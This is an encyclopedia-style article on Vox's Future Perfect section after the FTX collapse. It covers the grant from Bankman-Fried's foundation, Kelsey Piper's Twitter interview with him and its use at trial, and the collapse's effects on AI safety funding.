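# Vox's Future Perfect after the FTX collapse, November 2022 to 2023

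## Future Perfect and its grant from the Bankman-Fried foundation

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that uses ideas from effective altruism to choose what to cover. Vox launched it on 15 October 2018 under Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent, and Elbert Ventura, an editor. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 towards the first 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). The EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists James McClave, Animal Charity Evaluators and the BEMC Foundation among the later donors. In August 2022 the section had nine staff, who wrote about global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and risks from AI.

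Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and way of thinking that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It grew out of work by Oxford philosophers and New York charity researchers in the late 2000s, and its early followers gave mostly to cheap, well-tested health programmes such as malaria nets. Some took up "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Many later turned to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and from there to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. By 2022 most of the movement's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and from the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who gave through Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving).

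Bankman-Fried embraced EA as a student at MIT and went into finance to make money to give away. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then a cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In August 2022 he was worth about $12.8 billion, according to a Vox feature by Matthews that REDEF reproduced. His charities included the FTX Future Fund, which funded work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks, and Building a Stronger Future, a family foundation that he ran with his brother Gabe. The family foundation made the grant to Future Perfect.

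On 2 November 2022 the trade publication CoinDesk reported that Alameda held much of its assets in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them all because Alameda had spent billions of it. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December, and on 13 December US prosecutors unsealed an eight-count indictment that included wire fraud and money laundering. A New York jury convicted him in November 2023.

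### The grant, step by step

Building a Stronger Future awarded Future Perfect $200,000 in August 2022 for a reporting project in 2023. Matthews gave the fullest account of the terms in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, a Vox essay of 12 December 2022 that mainly argued that the culture of EA shared the blame. Future Perfect owned whatever it produced and kept its editorial independence, which Matthews called standard practice for all the section's grants. The Rockefeller money had apparently come with similar freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* described the section as having "very little editorial direction" from outside. Such terms stop a donor from dictating an article but don't prevent bias in a writer who already thinks well of the donor, which was the likelier risk at a section whose co-founder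 belonged to the donor's movement.

Accounts of the project's subject differ. A Washington Post story, republished by the Anchorage Daily News as *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO*, described it as covering climate change, global poverty and other societal challenges. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* applied the phrase "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress" to Future Perfect as a whole. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, applied the same phrase to the 2023 project and attributed it to a CNN newsletter of 19 December. Both descriptions could be right, since a series on bottlenecks might include clean energy and poverty. Neither mentions AI or pandemics, the causes Bankman-Fried was best known for funding.

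After FTX failed, Vox paused the project and added a standard disclosure of the grant and the pause to its articles on the affair. Fox News' *FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried denies he was trying to buy influence* quoted the disclosure that the family foundation had "awarded Vox's Future Perfect a grant for a 2023 reporting project". The quoted line did not include the amount.

A month after the bankruptcy, Vox had still not decided what to do with the money. Matthews wrote on 12 December that the staff were discussing "the best way to do good with it", and that giving it back was complicated because nobody could be sure it would reach the victims. That practical worry was fair, but the framing was odd for money that may have belonged to FTX's customers, who had a claim to it whatever good Vox might do with it. The sports and culture site Defector then emailed Matthews and three members of Vox's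 communications team to ask how much Future Perfect had spent and on what, and who was deciding what to do with the money and by when. Nobody replied before Defector published *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*.

Vox answered on 19 December, and Defector added the response to the article. Future Perfect had spent $14,000 before the news of the bankruptcy and suspected fraud, and the remaining $186,000 was still on hold. The section intended to turn over that balance "if and when a restitution fund is created", but Vox did not offer to replace the $14,000. Within a week, a promise of restitution had replaced the question of how to do good with the money. Vox gave no reason for the change in its statement, but prosecutors had unsealed the indictment in the meantime.

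Sources disagree on whether the $14,000 was suspended or spent. Mediaite, relaying CNN's Oliver Darcy, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the money "was suspended" before the news broke, and InfluenceWatch repeated the wording. In the statement that Defector printed, the word is "expended", and the Post also reported the money as spent. Somebody most likely misheard or mistyped the word, since Vox had no reason to suspend part of a grant before the trouble began.

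No announcement or news report shows that Vox paid the balance to the FTX estate, but a payment of this size could easily have gone unreported. According to the EA Forum post *FTX examiner report*, the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, and few of those repayments made the news.

Recipients of FTX money had a way to return it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, returned its grant in 2024, according to its *Funding from FTX*. In February 2025 two Democratic-aligned political committees refunded more than $4.4 million to the FTX Recovery Trust, which pays the exchange's creditors, but only after federal prosecutors pressed them (Sludge, 2025). Vox may never have faced such pressure. The estate's lawyers had concluded that the smallest gifts would cost more to pursue than they would bring in, though the cutoff they used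 is unclear. The deadline for suing recipients passed in November 2024, according to another Forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. After that, only its own promise still bound Vox, unless the estate had already sued it or the two had agreed to extend the deadline.

### Coverage of Bankman-Fried before the collapse

Matthews's feature on EA's new billions, the article that most needed a disclosure, had one. It came out in the same month as the award, and no later than 8 August, the date of its first clarification. In the text that REDEF reproduced, there is a disclosure in parentheses directly after the figure for Bankman-Fried's wealth that Future Perfect had received a project grant from "Bankman-Fried's philanthropic arm", but the sum is not given. Vox (2026) promises in its current ethics guidelines to disclose any current grant or investment relationship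 with a company it writes about, and the disclosure met that standard. One article is not enough evidence that every mention of Bankman-Fried between August and November carried the same notice.

The feature was friendly to Bankman-Fried, and in places it repeated the legend of the vegan billionaire who ate frozen Beyond Burgers, drove a Corolla and slept on a bean bag. But Matthews also devoted several paragraphs to the $10 million that Bankman-Fried had put behind Carrick Flynn, an EA candidate for Congress in Oregon. He called it a "big optical blunder" that risked making all of EA look like a cover for crypto interests. He also reported worries inside the movement about free spending. He noted that Bankman-Fried's fortune had dropped from $25.9 billion in March to $8.1 billion at the end of June, and warned that a movement relying on a handful of donors could come "crashing down".

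He meant a fall in the markets or a loss of public trust. The feature does not cover how FTX made its money or kept its customers' deposits. Matthews mentioned that Bankman-Fried had founded both the exchange and a crypto trading firm, but did not treat this as a conflict of interest. He examined how Bankman-Fried spent his fortune and hardly looked at where it came from. Other writers missed the same thing, but Future Perfect had more reason than most to look, because it had just taken some of the money.

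In his December essay, Matthews quoted a harsher criticism he had made in August, when he called it "actually morally questionable" to use Super Bowl ads and fashion spreads to draw ordinary people into crypto. The sentence does not appear in REDEF's copy of the feature, so he presumably wrote it elsewhere. He was criticizing the product and the advertising, and again did not address the company's finances. Matthews added that he had never met Bankman-Fried or talked to him one on one, though people from his charitable and political networks had pitched story ideas to Matthews a couple of times, copying Bankman-Fried.

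### The other newsrooms

Future Perfect's grant was among the smallest that American journalism received from Bankman-Fried's money. In the table, ProPublica's figures come from its own notice (ProPublica, 2022), which it later updated, because Defector printed much larger ones. The Semafor figure comes from Editor & Publisher's *Semafor banks $19 million in new funding*, and the figures for The Intercept and the Law and Justice Journalism Project come from Defector.

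| Recipient | Promised | Received | Fate of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Perfect | $200,000 | $200,000 | $14,000 spent; balance promised to a restitution fund; no payment known |
| ProPublica | $5 million over three years | $1.6 million | Agreement in November 2023 to return it to the FTX debtors |
| The Intercept | $4 million | $500,000 | Undecided in December 2022; no repayment known |
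| Semafor | About $10 million (an investment) | About $10 million | Repurchased in 2023, to go to FTX's creditors |
| Law and Justice Journalism Project | First year's funding | About $630,000 | Mostly spent on supporting journalists |

ProPublica, the non-profit investigative newsroom, handled the matter best. It had announced its grant, including the full amount, in February 2022. It suspended the grant on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and on 20 December it said it would return everything it had received. Axios' *Scoop* reported from a staff memo that the $1.6 million would be held in a separate account until a bankruptcy judge or other authority decided where it should go. This resolved the difficulty Matthews had raised eight days earlier, because ProPublica could give up the money before knowing who should receive it. ProPublica and the debtors reached their agreement eleven months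 later.

On 11 November, The Intercept ran a story about congressional races in Oregon that described Bankman-Fried's spending on Flynn but did not disclose his $500,000 grant to the outlet. When Defector asked about it, a spokesperson called the omission a mistake and said that The Intercept had since added an editor's note to all its articles mentioning him. The spokesperson also described its coverage of his politics as consistently critical. This has some support in a report from August, a month before the first payment, in which The Intercept (2022) covered the crypto industry's lobbying and political money and quoted a campaigner who said the industry had been "very happy to be unregulated". Vox disclosed its grant in a largely sympathetic feature, so a reader who judged scrutiny by disclosure alone would have wrongly rated Vox above The Intercept.

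Semafor, a news start-up, had sold Bankman-Fried a stake in the company. It told readers this on 13 November in *Sam Bankman-Fried had plans for a Matt-and-Nate-heavy Substack competitor*, without saying how much he had invested. A memo to staff on 2 December still gave no figure, though it mentioned that the company could buy out an investor who committed crimes. The amount became public in January 2023, when The New York Times reported that he had been the biggest outside investor, with $10 million; Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023) noted the story. That May, Semafor raised $19 million from other investors to replace him (Nishant, 2023, *Media start-up Semafor raises $19 million to buy out Sam Bankman-Fried's investment*). A grantee that had already spent its money could not raise investment to replace its funder in this way. The Block, a crypto news site, by contrast, kept Bankman-Fried's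 investment secret until the story came out in December, and told Axios that it had no plans to return the funds.

The Bankman-Fried foundation was the only funder in the first year of the Law and Justice Journalism Project, which helps reporters cover the criminal legal system. Its founder, Jessica Brand, told Defector that the project was looking for new funding.

### The dispute over taking the money

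With hindsight, Matthews wished that Future Perfect had never taken the grant, which had not helped the reporting and had put the section's reputation at risk. But he did not regret the decision given what the staff knew in August 2022. One main reason was that news organisations were desperate. Employment in American newsrooms had fallen by 26 per cent between 2008 and 2020, and neither digital advertising nor subscriptions had filled the gap. The other was that there was little sign then that the money was ill-gotten. He also thought the purpose of the money mattered, and considered the causes that Bankman-Fried's foundations supported worthwhile.

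Matthews's defence depends mainly on the second reason, which he made harder to defend in the same essay by calling crypto as a whole "a kind of royal scam" and granting that in this sense everybody knew Bankman-Fried was sketchy. He therefore has to argue that a newsroom may accept profits from a product he thought worthless, but not stolen deposits. Many people would accept that distinction, but it is more awkward for a publication about how to do good.

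Chris Roush, dean of the school of communications at Quinnipiac University, told the Post that recipients should have looked harder before accepting the money, because the crypto industry was volatile and revealed little about its finances. He also said they should return it promptly to avoid any appearance of impropriety. Richard Tofel, a former president of ProPublica, was more forgiving, telling the paper that nobody at the time seemed to doubt that Bankman-Fried was enormously rich. That is true, but it doesn't answer Roush, who was concerned about where the wealth came from.

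Our World in Data, a research site that publishes statistics on global problems, did what Roush recommended. The FTX Future Fund had offered it $7.5 million, but its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, that the trustees had turned the money down after due diligence and other checks. Roser did not say what the checks found, so the case does not prove that anyone could have spotted the fraud from outside, but it shows that a sympathetic recipient could look at the same donor and refuse a far larger sum than Future Perfect's grant. Roush's advice did not depend on catching the fraud. A donor's closed accounts are themselves a reason for caution, and Future Perfect could have known that in August.

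The press tended to suspect something cruder, that Bankman-Fried had bought favourable coverage. He denied it at a New York Times event on 30 November, saying he had no governance over the outlets and had not sought any. His denial was weak evidence by then, but the dates support it in Future Perfect's case. Matthews first wrote about EA in 2013. In *Future Perfect*, a talk on the section's first year, Piper recalled hearing of the plan for the section at an EA conference in 2018, where Matthews was telling people about the Rockefeller grant. The sympathy for EA predated Bankman-Fried's grant by years, and probably did more to attract the grant than the grant did to sustain it.

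Defector, which is owned by its staff and funded by subscribers, also rejected the idea that the grant had bought loyalty. It argued that the harm lay in dependence, because each such grant helps entrench a system in which newsrooms see begging from the very rich as their best chance of survival. The more newsrooms rely on such money, it argued, the more likely some are to end up with stolen funds. Defector wanted public funding for the media, democratically controlled newsrooms and far more openness about who pays for what. It agreed with Matthews that the news business is broken and did not much blame anyone for taking the money. But while Matthews treated the shortage of money as a reason to accept the grant, Defector saw it as a reason to change how journalism is funded, though that would not have helped an editor who needed money in August 2022.

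The argument from dependence fits the Law and Justice Journalism Project exactly. It fits The Intercept fairly well, since the lost payments left "a significant hole in our budget", as The Intercept wrote in a fundraising email. It fits Future Perfect less well, because the section had other donors and lost one project. Future Perfect's dependence was of a different kind, since one of its earlier donors, Animal Charity Evaluators, was itself part of the EA movement. Turning Bankman-Fried down would have spared the section some embarrassment, but it would have remained about as close to the people it covered.

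## The Twitter interview with Sam Bankman-Fried

Future Perfect published one of Bankman-Fried's most damaging interviews five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, while Vox still held most of the foundation's money. Kelsey Piper, a senior reporter at the section who was involved in EA, interviewed him by direct message on Twitter. She had interviewed him over Zoom in May 2022 for a profile, and she wrote to him again on 13 November. She explained in Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself* that she did not expect an answer, because people under investigation by both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice rarely give one. He replied late on 15 November, when it was past midnight in the Bahamas, and they exchanged messages for more than an hour.

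The next morning Piper emailed Bankman-Fried from her Vox account. She said she was writing about "what you said happened and your plans now", and asked him to confirm that nobody else had got into his Twitter account. He replied that it was still him. His lawyer declined to comment. Vox published the article that day, 16 November, and much of it was screenshots of the messages.

### What he told Piper

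The night before the exchange, Piper had listened again to her earlier interview with Bankman-Fried. In it she had compared starting a crypto company with starting a tobacco company to make billions, and had asked whether there was a line he would not cross even for a good cause. He said there had to be one, or the harm could far outweigh the good. He added that a business that hurts the world also does secondary damage, for example to its owner's partnerships. Piper included that answer in her article, which the crypto outlet Odaily Planet Daily translated as *SBF replied to my private message* (2022).

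On Twitter, Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether his earlier answer had been an off-the-cuff one for public relations. He told her it was "not true, not really", and that some of the decade's most beloved people were "basically shams". She then asked, in a single message, whether "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front" and whether people simply like winners and hate losers. He answered "yeah", then said that wasn't all of it but was "a lot". When she said he had been very good at talking about ethics for someone who saw it as a game, he replied that he'd had to be, because reputations depend on it. He called it a "dumb game" in which "woke westerners" say the right things so that everyone likes them.

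Piper also asked whether Bankman-Fried thought "unethical" was just a word people use for losers. He brought up Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance. A month earlier, he said, people had treated Zhao as a warning against unethical business, and now they treated him as "a hero". He asked whether Zhao had won by being virtuous or by having the "bigger balance sheet". In the same conversation, according to TechCrunch's *SBF regrets declaring FTX bankrupt*, he said he had not wanted to do "sketchy stuff", because it had "huge negative effects".

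Bankman-Fried had lobbied in Washington for a legal framework for crypto, and had mostly avoided attacking regulators as other executives did. Piper asked whether that too had been public relations. He replied "Just PR", then "fuck regulators", adding that they made everything worse and did not protect customers. He thought regulators could only push for more or less business and for higher or lower barriers to entry, and that neither choice separated good firms from bad ones. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried says 'f\*ck regulators' in wide-ranging interview with Vox* (2022) also quoted his view that the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces US sanctions, was the biggest single threat to America's position as a superpower. Hours later he tweeted that some of his comments had been "thoughtless or overly strong" and that regulators had "an impossible job".

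An earlier private message suggests that "just PR" was itself an exaggeration. In October 2022 Bankman-Fried had published a blog post on the crypto legislation he wanted, and much of the industry attacked it for conceding too much. Frank Chaparro, a reporter at The Block, asked him how much lobbying he would do after that. Axios' *SBF's private messages with reporters revealed in court* reported that he said he would more or less stop. He called his critics stupid and said they were about to hand the industry to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, "on a silver platter". He seems to have seen lobbying as a way to avoid a worse regulator, which was self-interested but more than image-making.

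Piper then asked Bankman-Fried whether his tweet that FTX never invested its customers' deposits was untrue. He called the tweet "factually accurate". She asked whether he just meant that Alameda, technically, had invested them, and he agreed.

Bankman-Fried stopped short of saying that FTX had lent the deposits to Alameda, writing that it was "messier and more organic than that". He said he had believed that Alameda had enough collateral to cover its borrowing, and he blamed bad accounting for hiding how much it owed. Each decision had seemed fine to him, he said, and he had not seen what they added up to until the end. Given another chance, he said, he would have kept better books and separated Alameda from FTX once the exchange could survive alone. Hundreds of millions of dollars had left FTX just after the bankruptcy filing. He attributed this to a hack, either by a former employee or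 through malware on a former employee's computer.

Other evidence already contradicted Bankman-Fried's story of honest confusion. The week before, Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had told her staff that the firm had used FTX customers' money to repay its lenders. She said Bankman-Fried had known, along with FTX's co-founder Gary Wang and its director of engineering, Nishad Singh. Reuters had reported that a hidden "backdoor" in FTX's bookkeeping software let Alameda withdraw deposits without setting off internal warnings. The interview's largest gap was that Piper did not ask about the backdoor.

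Peter Easton, an accounting professor at Notre Dame, gave the fullest account of the missing money at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023. *The FTX trial, day eleven*, an instalment of Molly White's newsletter, describes how he traced payments through FTX's and Alameda's bank accounts. He found that a $292 million investment in Modulo Capital came entirely from customers' money, as did at least $493 million of the $551 million invested in Genesis Digital Assets, a crypto mining company. The defence argued that nobody can follow particular dollars through a pooled account, and it pointed to what looked like an error in one of Easton's charts. White responded that the pooling argument works only if the account holds enough other money to cover the spending, and that Alameda owed more than it had.

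Bankman-Fried mainly regretted filing for bankruptcy. Business Insider (2022) quoted him as calling it "maybe my single biggest fuckup" and the one thing everyone had told him to do. He claimed that without it, customers could have started withdrawing their money within a month and would have got all of it back. Instead, he said, the new management was trying to "burn it all to the ground out of shame". He gave himself two weeks to raise $8 billion. No investor had shown any sign of committing money, and by then a rescue would probably have needed consent from creditors and the bankruptcy court.

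### What "mostly a front" meant

Many readers took the ethics exchange as a confession that his altruism had been a pretence and that he gave to charity for the sake of his reputation. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Sam Bankman-Fried Admits the "Ethics Stuff" Was "Mostly a Front"*, treated the exchange as an apparent admission about his effective altruism. A New Yorker essay, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, noted that people immediately took his remarks as confirmation that EA as a whole was a sham.

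Several members of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, read the answer more narrowly. Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, someone who believes the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Taken alone, that theory seems to permit fraud in a good enough cause, so many people in EA say they also accept side constraints, moral rules that hold even when breaking them seems to produce more good. On the narrower reading, "the ethics stuff" meant these constraints. Bankman-Fried was admitting that he had professed them for show, and he may still have believed in maximizing good.

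The narrow reading fits the preceding questions better. Piper had asked whether Bankman-Fried had meant his earlier statement that there are lines one should not cross. Her question was not about his donations or why he made them.

But the narrow reading also has a problem, because what he had told her in the first interview was hardly a side constraint. He had said that crossing the line would do more harm than good, which is a utilitarian reason for having a line. On Twitter he gave nearly the same reason when he said that sketchy conduct had huge negative effects, so he still accepted the argument for the rule he was disowning. Perhaps he had never worked out a consistent view.

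Piper had also asked him two things at once. His "yeah" may have answered the second half of her message, about how people treat winners and losers. In that case he was describing how the public judges people and saying little about his own beliefs. His comments on Zhao and on "woke westerners" fit this reading well, since both are complaints about how people earn a good reputation.

The headlines therefore went further than the text, which supports only the conclusion that Bankman-Fried had misled Piper about his moral limits and thought the public cared more about success than conduct. The exchange leaves open whether he had ever wanted to do good, since a man can sincerely want to improve the world and also lie and steal. Later Future Perfect essays discussed whether utilitarian reasoning led him to lie and steal.

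White warned in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that all of Bankman-Fried's interviews after the collapse were aimed solely at keeping him out of jail. That is a good reason to distrust what he told Piper about accounting, because fraud requires intent and he was presenting himself as careless. It casts much less doubt on his remarks about ethics and regulators, which could only hurt him. At the New York Times event on 30 November he backed away from much of what he had told Piper, but by then he had had two weeks to see the damage.

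### Whether the conversation was on the record

Bankman-Fried objected as soon as the article came out. He messaged Piper that he "didn't mean those to all be on the record" and asked if she could take the article down, but she left it up. On Twitter, he wrote that he had talked to "a friend of mine", who had then published messages he had not intended to be public.

Journalists treat a conversation as off the record only if both sides agree beforehand. Bankman-Fried knew this rule. Piper had explained it at the start of their May interview, and he had been politely impatient because he had heard it so often. His message to Chaparro, sent only weeks before, began "OFF THE RECORD". He wrote nothing like that to Piper until after she had published. The word "all" in his complaint even suggests that he had expected her to use some of the messages.

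Bankman-Fried's claim that he and Kelsey Piper were friends was also weak. A Vox spokesperson said that, apart from the earlier interview, they had interacted directly only a few times, several years before, through "overlapping social and professional networks". His lawyers later told the court that he had known her for a decade and considered her a friend. Both accounts could be true if he counted an old acquaintance from EA circles as a friend, but that would not mean she had promised him confidentiality.

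Some members of the EA Forum still thought that Piper had taken advantage of Bankman-Fried. Her messages were chatty and included emoji reactions, and she had not opened by asking for an interview. Her email the next morning asked him only to confirm his identity, and the article it described, about the collapse and his plans, would not have led him to expect a passage on whether his ethics were a front. The most persistent critic argued that she could have asked his permission to publish the messages, and that she had not done so because she could predict he would refuse.

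Piper replied on the Forum that Bankman-Fried had given on-the-record interviews to The New York Times and The Washington Post in the days before their conversation, and that straight after it he had apparently called another journalist and insulted his own lawyer on the record. She added that he must have known investigators would subpoena his messages. She said she would have felt differently if they had talked over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. If he had answered her email by asking to go off the record, she would probably have worked with him to some degree, although the convention did not oblige her to.

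She had first written that she thought he was "comfortable" with publication, but after criticism she changed this and called the original wording "kind of absurd". She now thought he had known an article was coming but had not expected it to include the most embarrassing parts. She also admitted that she had been less careful with him than with most people, because some $10 billion was missing and she felt a duty to find out what had happened to it. Normally she would hesitate to interview somebody who might be on mind-altering drugs, would remind an unsure interviewee that the conversation could appear in print, and might check before using an especially damaging quotation.

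Piper rejected breaking promises for the greater good, but insisted that this was different because she had promised him nothing and had only declined to urge him to protect himself. She also suggested that journalism might adopt something like the Miranda warning, the statement of rights that American police read to suspects before questioning. Reporters would have to explain the rules in set words, including how to opt out, and could not quote anyone who had not heard them. No such norm existed, but she said she would support one.

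Piper's critics were right that she could have asked Bankman-Fried before publishing, and her belief that he expected an article does not fully answer them. The better defence is the public interest. Bankman-Fried was an experienced interviewee at the centre of an enormous financial collapse, and he was still trying to raise billions from investors based on his own account of it. A reporter who lets such a person decide whether his words are published puts his interests ahead of other people's. Not asking would have been much harder to excuse with someone less used to the press.

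Future Perfect also had its own reason to publish the messages. It had taken money from Bankman-Fried's foundation and, as one Forum member pointed out, would have looked far worse if it had hidden what he said. Piper wrote, "It is not my job to protect EA". She thought he might have assumed that one person in the movement would not hurt another.

### The messages in court

Prosecutors introduced the messages at Bankman-Fried's trial on 18 October 2023. Mark Cohen, one of his lawyers, objected at a sidebar, out of the jury's hearing. The defence argued that the messages were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. It also argued that they would prejudice the jury more than inform it, because they were off-the-cuff musings to a friend, without context, and that Bankman-Fried had written them after the alleged crimes were over.

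The hearsay objection was weak, since American rules of evidence generally let prosecutors use a defendant's own statements against him. Cohen also worried that the words "unethical shit" and the message in which Bankman-Fried called Singh "ashamed and guilty" would prejudice the jury. Judge Lewis Kaplan pointed out that Singh's guilty plea to six felonies was more likely to affect the jury's view of Singh. The defence also feared that prosecutors would use "fuck regulators" to argue that Bankman-Fried's work with regulators had been a sham, but Kaplan thought the message would be useful context on that subject.

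Danielle Sassoon, for the prosecution, answered that courts routinely admit what defendants say after the event, including after arrest. She also used the defence's claim of friendship to support admitting the messages. If Bankman-Fried believed he was talking privately to someone he trusted, she argued, that was "highly probative that what he's saying here is truthful". The messages hurt him because they incriminated him, and that did not make them unfair. Her argument required only that he believed they were friends, so it did not matter that Vox disputed this. Kaplan overruled all the objections.

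The jury saw the messages on the same day as the public statements they undercut. Prosecutors introduced Bankman-Fried's testimony to Congress, his blog posts on regulation and his tweets through Eliora Katz, a lobbyist for FTX's American arm. In one clip, from December 2021, he promised legislators "complete transparency" at FTX. He testified in his own defence later in October. On cross-examination, Sassoon asked whether he had said "fuck regulators" in private, and he replied that he had said it once.

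Bankman-Fried's message to Chaparro also went into evidence, although he had marked it off the record. An off-the-record agreement binds the journalist and doesn't protect against a subpoena, so Piper's silence about the rules left his messages to her open to publication but probably made little difference in court. Nobody can say how much weight the jurors gave the messages, since they also had Easton's tracing of the money and the testimony of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues.

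The jury found him guilty on all seven counts, and in March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence on 12 June 2026, days after he applied for a presidential pardon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, as Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reported.

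## What the collapse did to AI safety funding

FTX's failure cut off one of the largest sources of money for AI safety research. The Future Fund had launched in late February 2022 and lasted less than nine months. In a June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 went to AI, totaling $20 million and averaging roughly $260,000 each. Those for work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes averaged about $1 million.

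The AI grants were small mainly because of how the fund chose them. It gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, let them pick the recipients, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through this scheme, which the fund called regranting. The largest of them, $5 million, went to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety. Many recipients were individuals who were early in their careers and had no reserves to fall back on if a payment didn't arrive.

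Estimates of the fund's final size vary. Burja put its commitments at $160 million. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* gave a figure of more than $190 million, but that seems to cover a wider group, since Gamboa (2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had together given $190 million to all causes. For AI safety alone, the LessWrong post *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated about $32 million between February and August 2022. It excluded later grants because many had to be returned to the bankruptcy estate.

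The fund's team, which included the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund probably could not honour many of its grant commitments. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) relayed a Reuters report that some researchers at top universities never received their promised grants, while others were trying to repay theirs before anyone could order them to. Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave a PhD at Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through, according to PYMNTS. GZERO Media reported in 2023 that FTX's new management was looking at whether it could recover $6.5 million already paid to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

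### The $530 million figure

In late 2022 The New York Times reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, broke the figure down. About $500 million was a single investment in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The Future Fund had earmarked the other $30 million for AI safety, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center. The $30 million is close to the LessWrong estimate.

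The article warned that much of the $530 million might have to be returned. That was a reasonable fear for the grants, but FTX had received shares for the $500 million it put into Anthropic, and its estate could sell those shares to other investors while Anthropic kept the cash. The money at risk for the other recipients was about 6 per cent of the total. It is also debatable how much of the $500 million counts as AI safety funding, since Anthropic builds and sells AI models as well as studying how to make them safe.

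The $30 million figure understates what the field lost because it leaves out the grants that would have followed. Inside Philanthropy reported that people had expected the Future Fund to supply as much as 40 per cent of EA's longtermist grants in 2022. In May of that year, MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried was worth an estimated $24 billion and meant to give away essentially all of it. Organisations had hired and planned expecting some of that money, and past grants cannot show how much they were counting on.

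### FTX's stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to mention the Anthropic investment in his defence at trial. On 8 October 2023 prosecutors asked the judge to exclude any defence evidence about it as irrelevant, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported. Ten days later the prosecution's accounting expert, Peter Easton, used the investment to show where the money had come from. He calculated that at least $384 million of the $500 million must have belonged to FTX customers, according to White. The prosecution's positions were consistent, because the investment's later value has no bearing on whether Bankman-Fried was entitled to spend customers' deposits.

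Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) listed the stake in Anthropic, the rebound in crypto prices and the reconstruction of FTX's records among the reasons FTX expected to repay everyone. Axios thought the shares might sell for well over $2 billion. They sold for less, probably because Anthropic had issued new shares since FTX invested, which left the estate with about 8 per cent of the company.

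In March 2024 the estate arranged to sell $884 million of the shares, as Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported. The buyers included ATIC, a company associated with Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, and the trading firm Jane Street. The estate later sold its last 15 million shares for more than $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. The sales totaled over $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

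The estate gave up a far larger gain by selling its Anthropic shares in 2024. Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. An 8 per cent stake would be worth about $77 billion at that valuation, though further share issues would have reduced the estate's holding to well below 8 per cent. But the estate owed money to a million customers and could hardly hold shares in a young company for years, and nobody in 2024 could count on such a rise. The proceeds were never going to fund AI safety research, because they belonged to the people FTX owed.

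### Open Philanthropy's response

Open Philanthropy, the remaining large funder, set out its position on the day the Future Fund's team resigned. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, wrote on the EA Forum that none of the money it directed was invested in FTX or otherwise exposed to it. Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions of dollars on its longtermist causes over the coming decades, but it would raise the standard a project had to meet to get a grant. Karnofsky reasoned that if FTX's grantees now applied to Open Philanthropy as well, it would have more projects to choose from and would have to fund a smaller share of them.

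FTX's collapse was only one cause of the funding shortage. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's available capital had also fallen over the previous year, partly because of a drop in the share price of Meta, the parent company of Facebook, which Dustin Moskovitz co-founded. Inside Philanthropy reported that Moskovitz's net worth had fallen from $21 billion in November 2021 to about $12 billion, though Karnofsky cautioned that such public estimates left out money already in foundations. Open Philanthropy's bar for grants would still have risen somewhat if FTX had survived.

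Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the EA community while it decided how far to raise its bar for funding. Karnofsky hoped the pause would last about a month. Open Philanthropy allowed exceptions for urgent requests that seemed very likely to succeed, especially small ones, and would honour its existing commitments. It kept its calls for applications open, but staff would mostly wait to assess new applications. Grantees who had lost FTX funding could be considered if their work fell within Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but they would compete with everyone else.

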